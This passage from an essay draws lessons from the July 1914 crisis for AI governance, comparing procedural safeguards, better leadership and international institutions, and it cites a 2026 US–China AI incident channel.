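History does not show that dangerous conditions reliably produce the same result. *What is Escalation* (2024), a study of how to measure crises, points out that the same move, such as mobilizing troops on a border, can be followed by calm in one crisis and instability in the next. It calls the crises before the First World War the most obvious example.

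Defenders of the structural view can answer that people can look for causes without being fatalists. Jones and Weinrich explain that people after the war found it too hard to accept that such a catastrophe might have had no major causes. They reasoned that if they could identify the causes, they could deal with them and prevent another war. Their wish for structural explanations is a reason to be suspicious of those explanations, but it also shows that they were not fatalists. Zwetsloot and Dafoe end by calling the interlocked fates of nations "a source of hope".

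They can also point out that their claim is about likelihood. They call the railways "a contributing factor", and something can contribute to a war by raising its chance from 5 to 10 per cent. The widespread view that the war was avoidable does not count against this claim. If the railways turned out not to have mattered, Schroeder would still provide a structural explanation. But this defence does not work for the claim about single agents, which is about how much individual decisions matter. The evidence from July 1914 is mostly against that claim.

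### Slower procedures, better decisions or stronger institutions

Policymakers who want to learn from 1914 will draw different lessons depending on which historian they read.

| What went wrong in 1914 | What might have helped | What this suggests for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders had very little time after Russia's general mobilization, and Germany had only one plan | A German army that could mobilize and wait | Human checks before irreversible steps, and systems that operators can stop partway |
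| Leaders made careless promises and unclear threats | Conditions on Germany's promise, and an early British warning | Governments and companies that say plainly what they will do, and make no open-ended commitments |
| The powers had stopped restraining one another and their own allies | A European investigation of the Sarajevo murders | Common rules and inspections, with each government also restraining its own companies |

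*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) favours the procedural approach and recommends safeguards that preserve the chance to verify what is happening and to deliberate before anyone does something irreversible. Kilian similarly proposes ways to shut down runaway systems, and pauses at chosen points in development rather than a complete halt. This advice is sound whatever happened in 1914. But extra time helps only if people use it, and Germany's leaders had three weeks in July to reconsider and did not. The German plan more specifically shows the need to keep an alternative ready, so that stopping does not mean losing everything.

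Better decisions by leaders would probably have been the quickest remedy in July 1914, and they may be the quickest for AI too, since a company can delay a release tomorrow while a treaty takes years. But nobody can count on having good leaders when a crisis comes. Lebow's account strengthens this objection, because it holds that the person best placed to prevent the war was Franz Ferdinand, whose assassination set off the crisis.

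Institutions depend less on luck but are much harder to build. Rendall and colleagues discuss an international agency, and even an international monopoly on advanced AI research, but note that such proposals face some of the obstacles that have long held up international control of atomic energy. They are more hopeful about joint safety research, and suggest bringing Chinese experts into existing forums as an early step. Schroeder would probably have added that a government that wants to prevent a war has to restrain its own side as well as talk to its rival. For AI, that means restraining its own companies.

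A recent case shows how these approaches overlap. According to Axios, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI in September 2026, along with a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI*, published in Tech Policy Press, argues that rivals need this kind of arrangement, as they did in the nuclear age, precisely because they do not trust each other. A channel can give governments more time to respond and help them correct a misunderstanding. A regular dialogue might eventually become more like an institution, but only if both governments accept limits on what their companies and armies may do.

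Governments in 1914 had plenty of channels of communication, but Sazonov lied through them and Bethmann let Russia see only half of his diplomacy. Even the most direct channel, between the German and Russian emperors, delayed Russia's general mobilization by less than a day.
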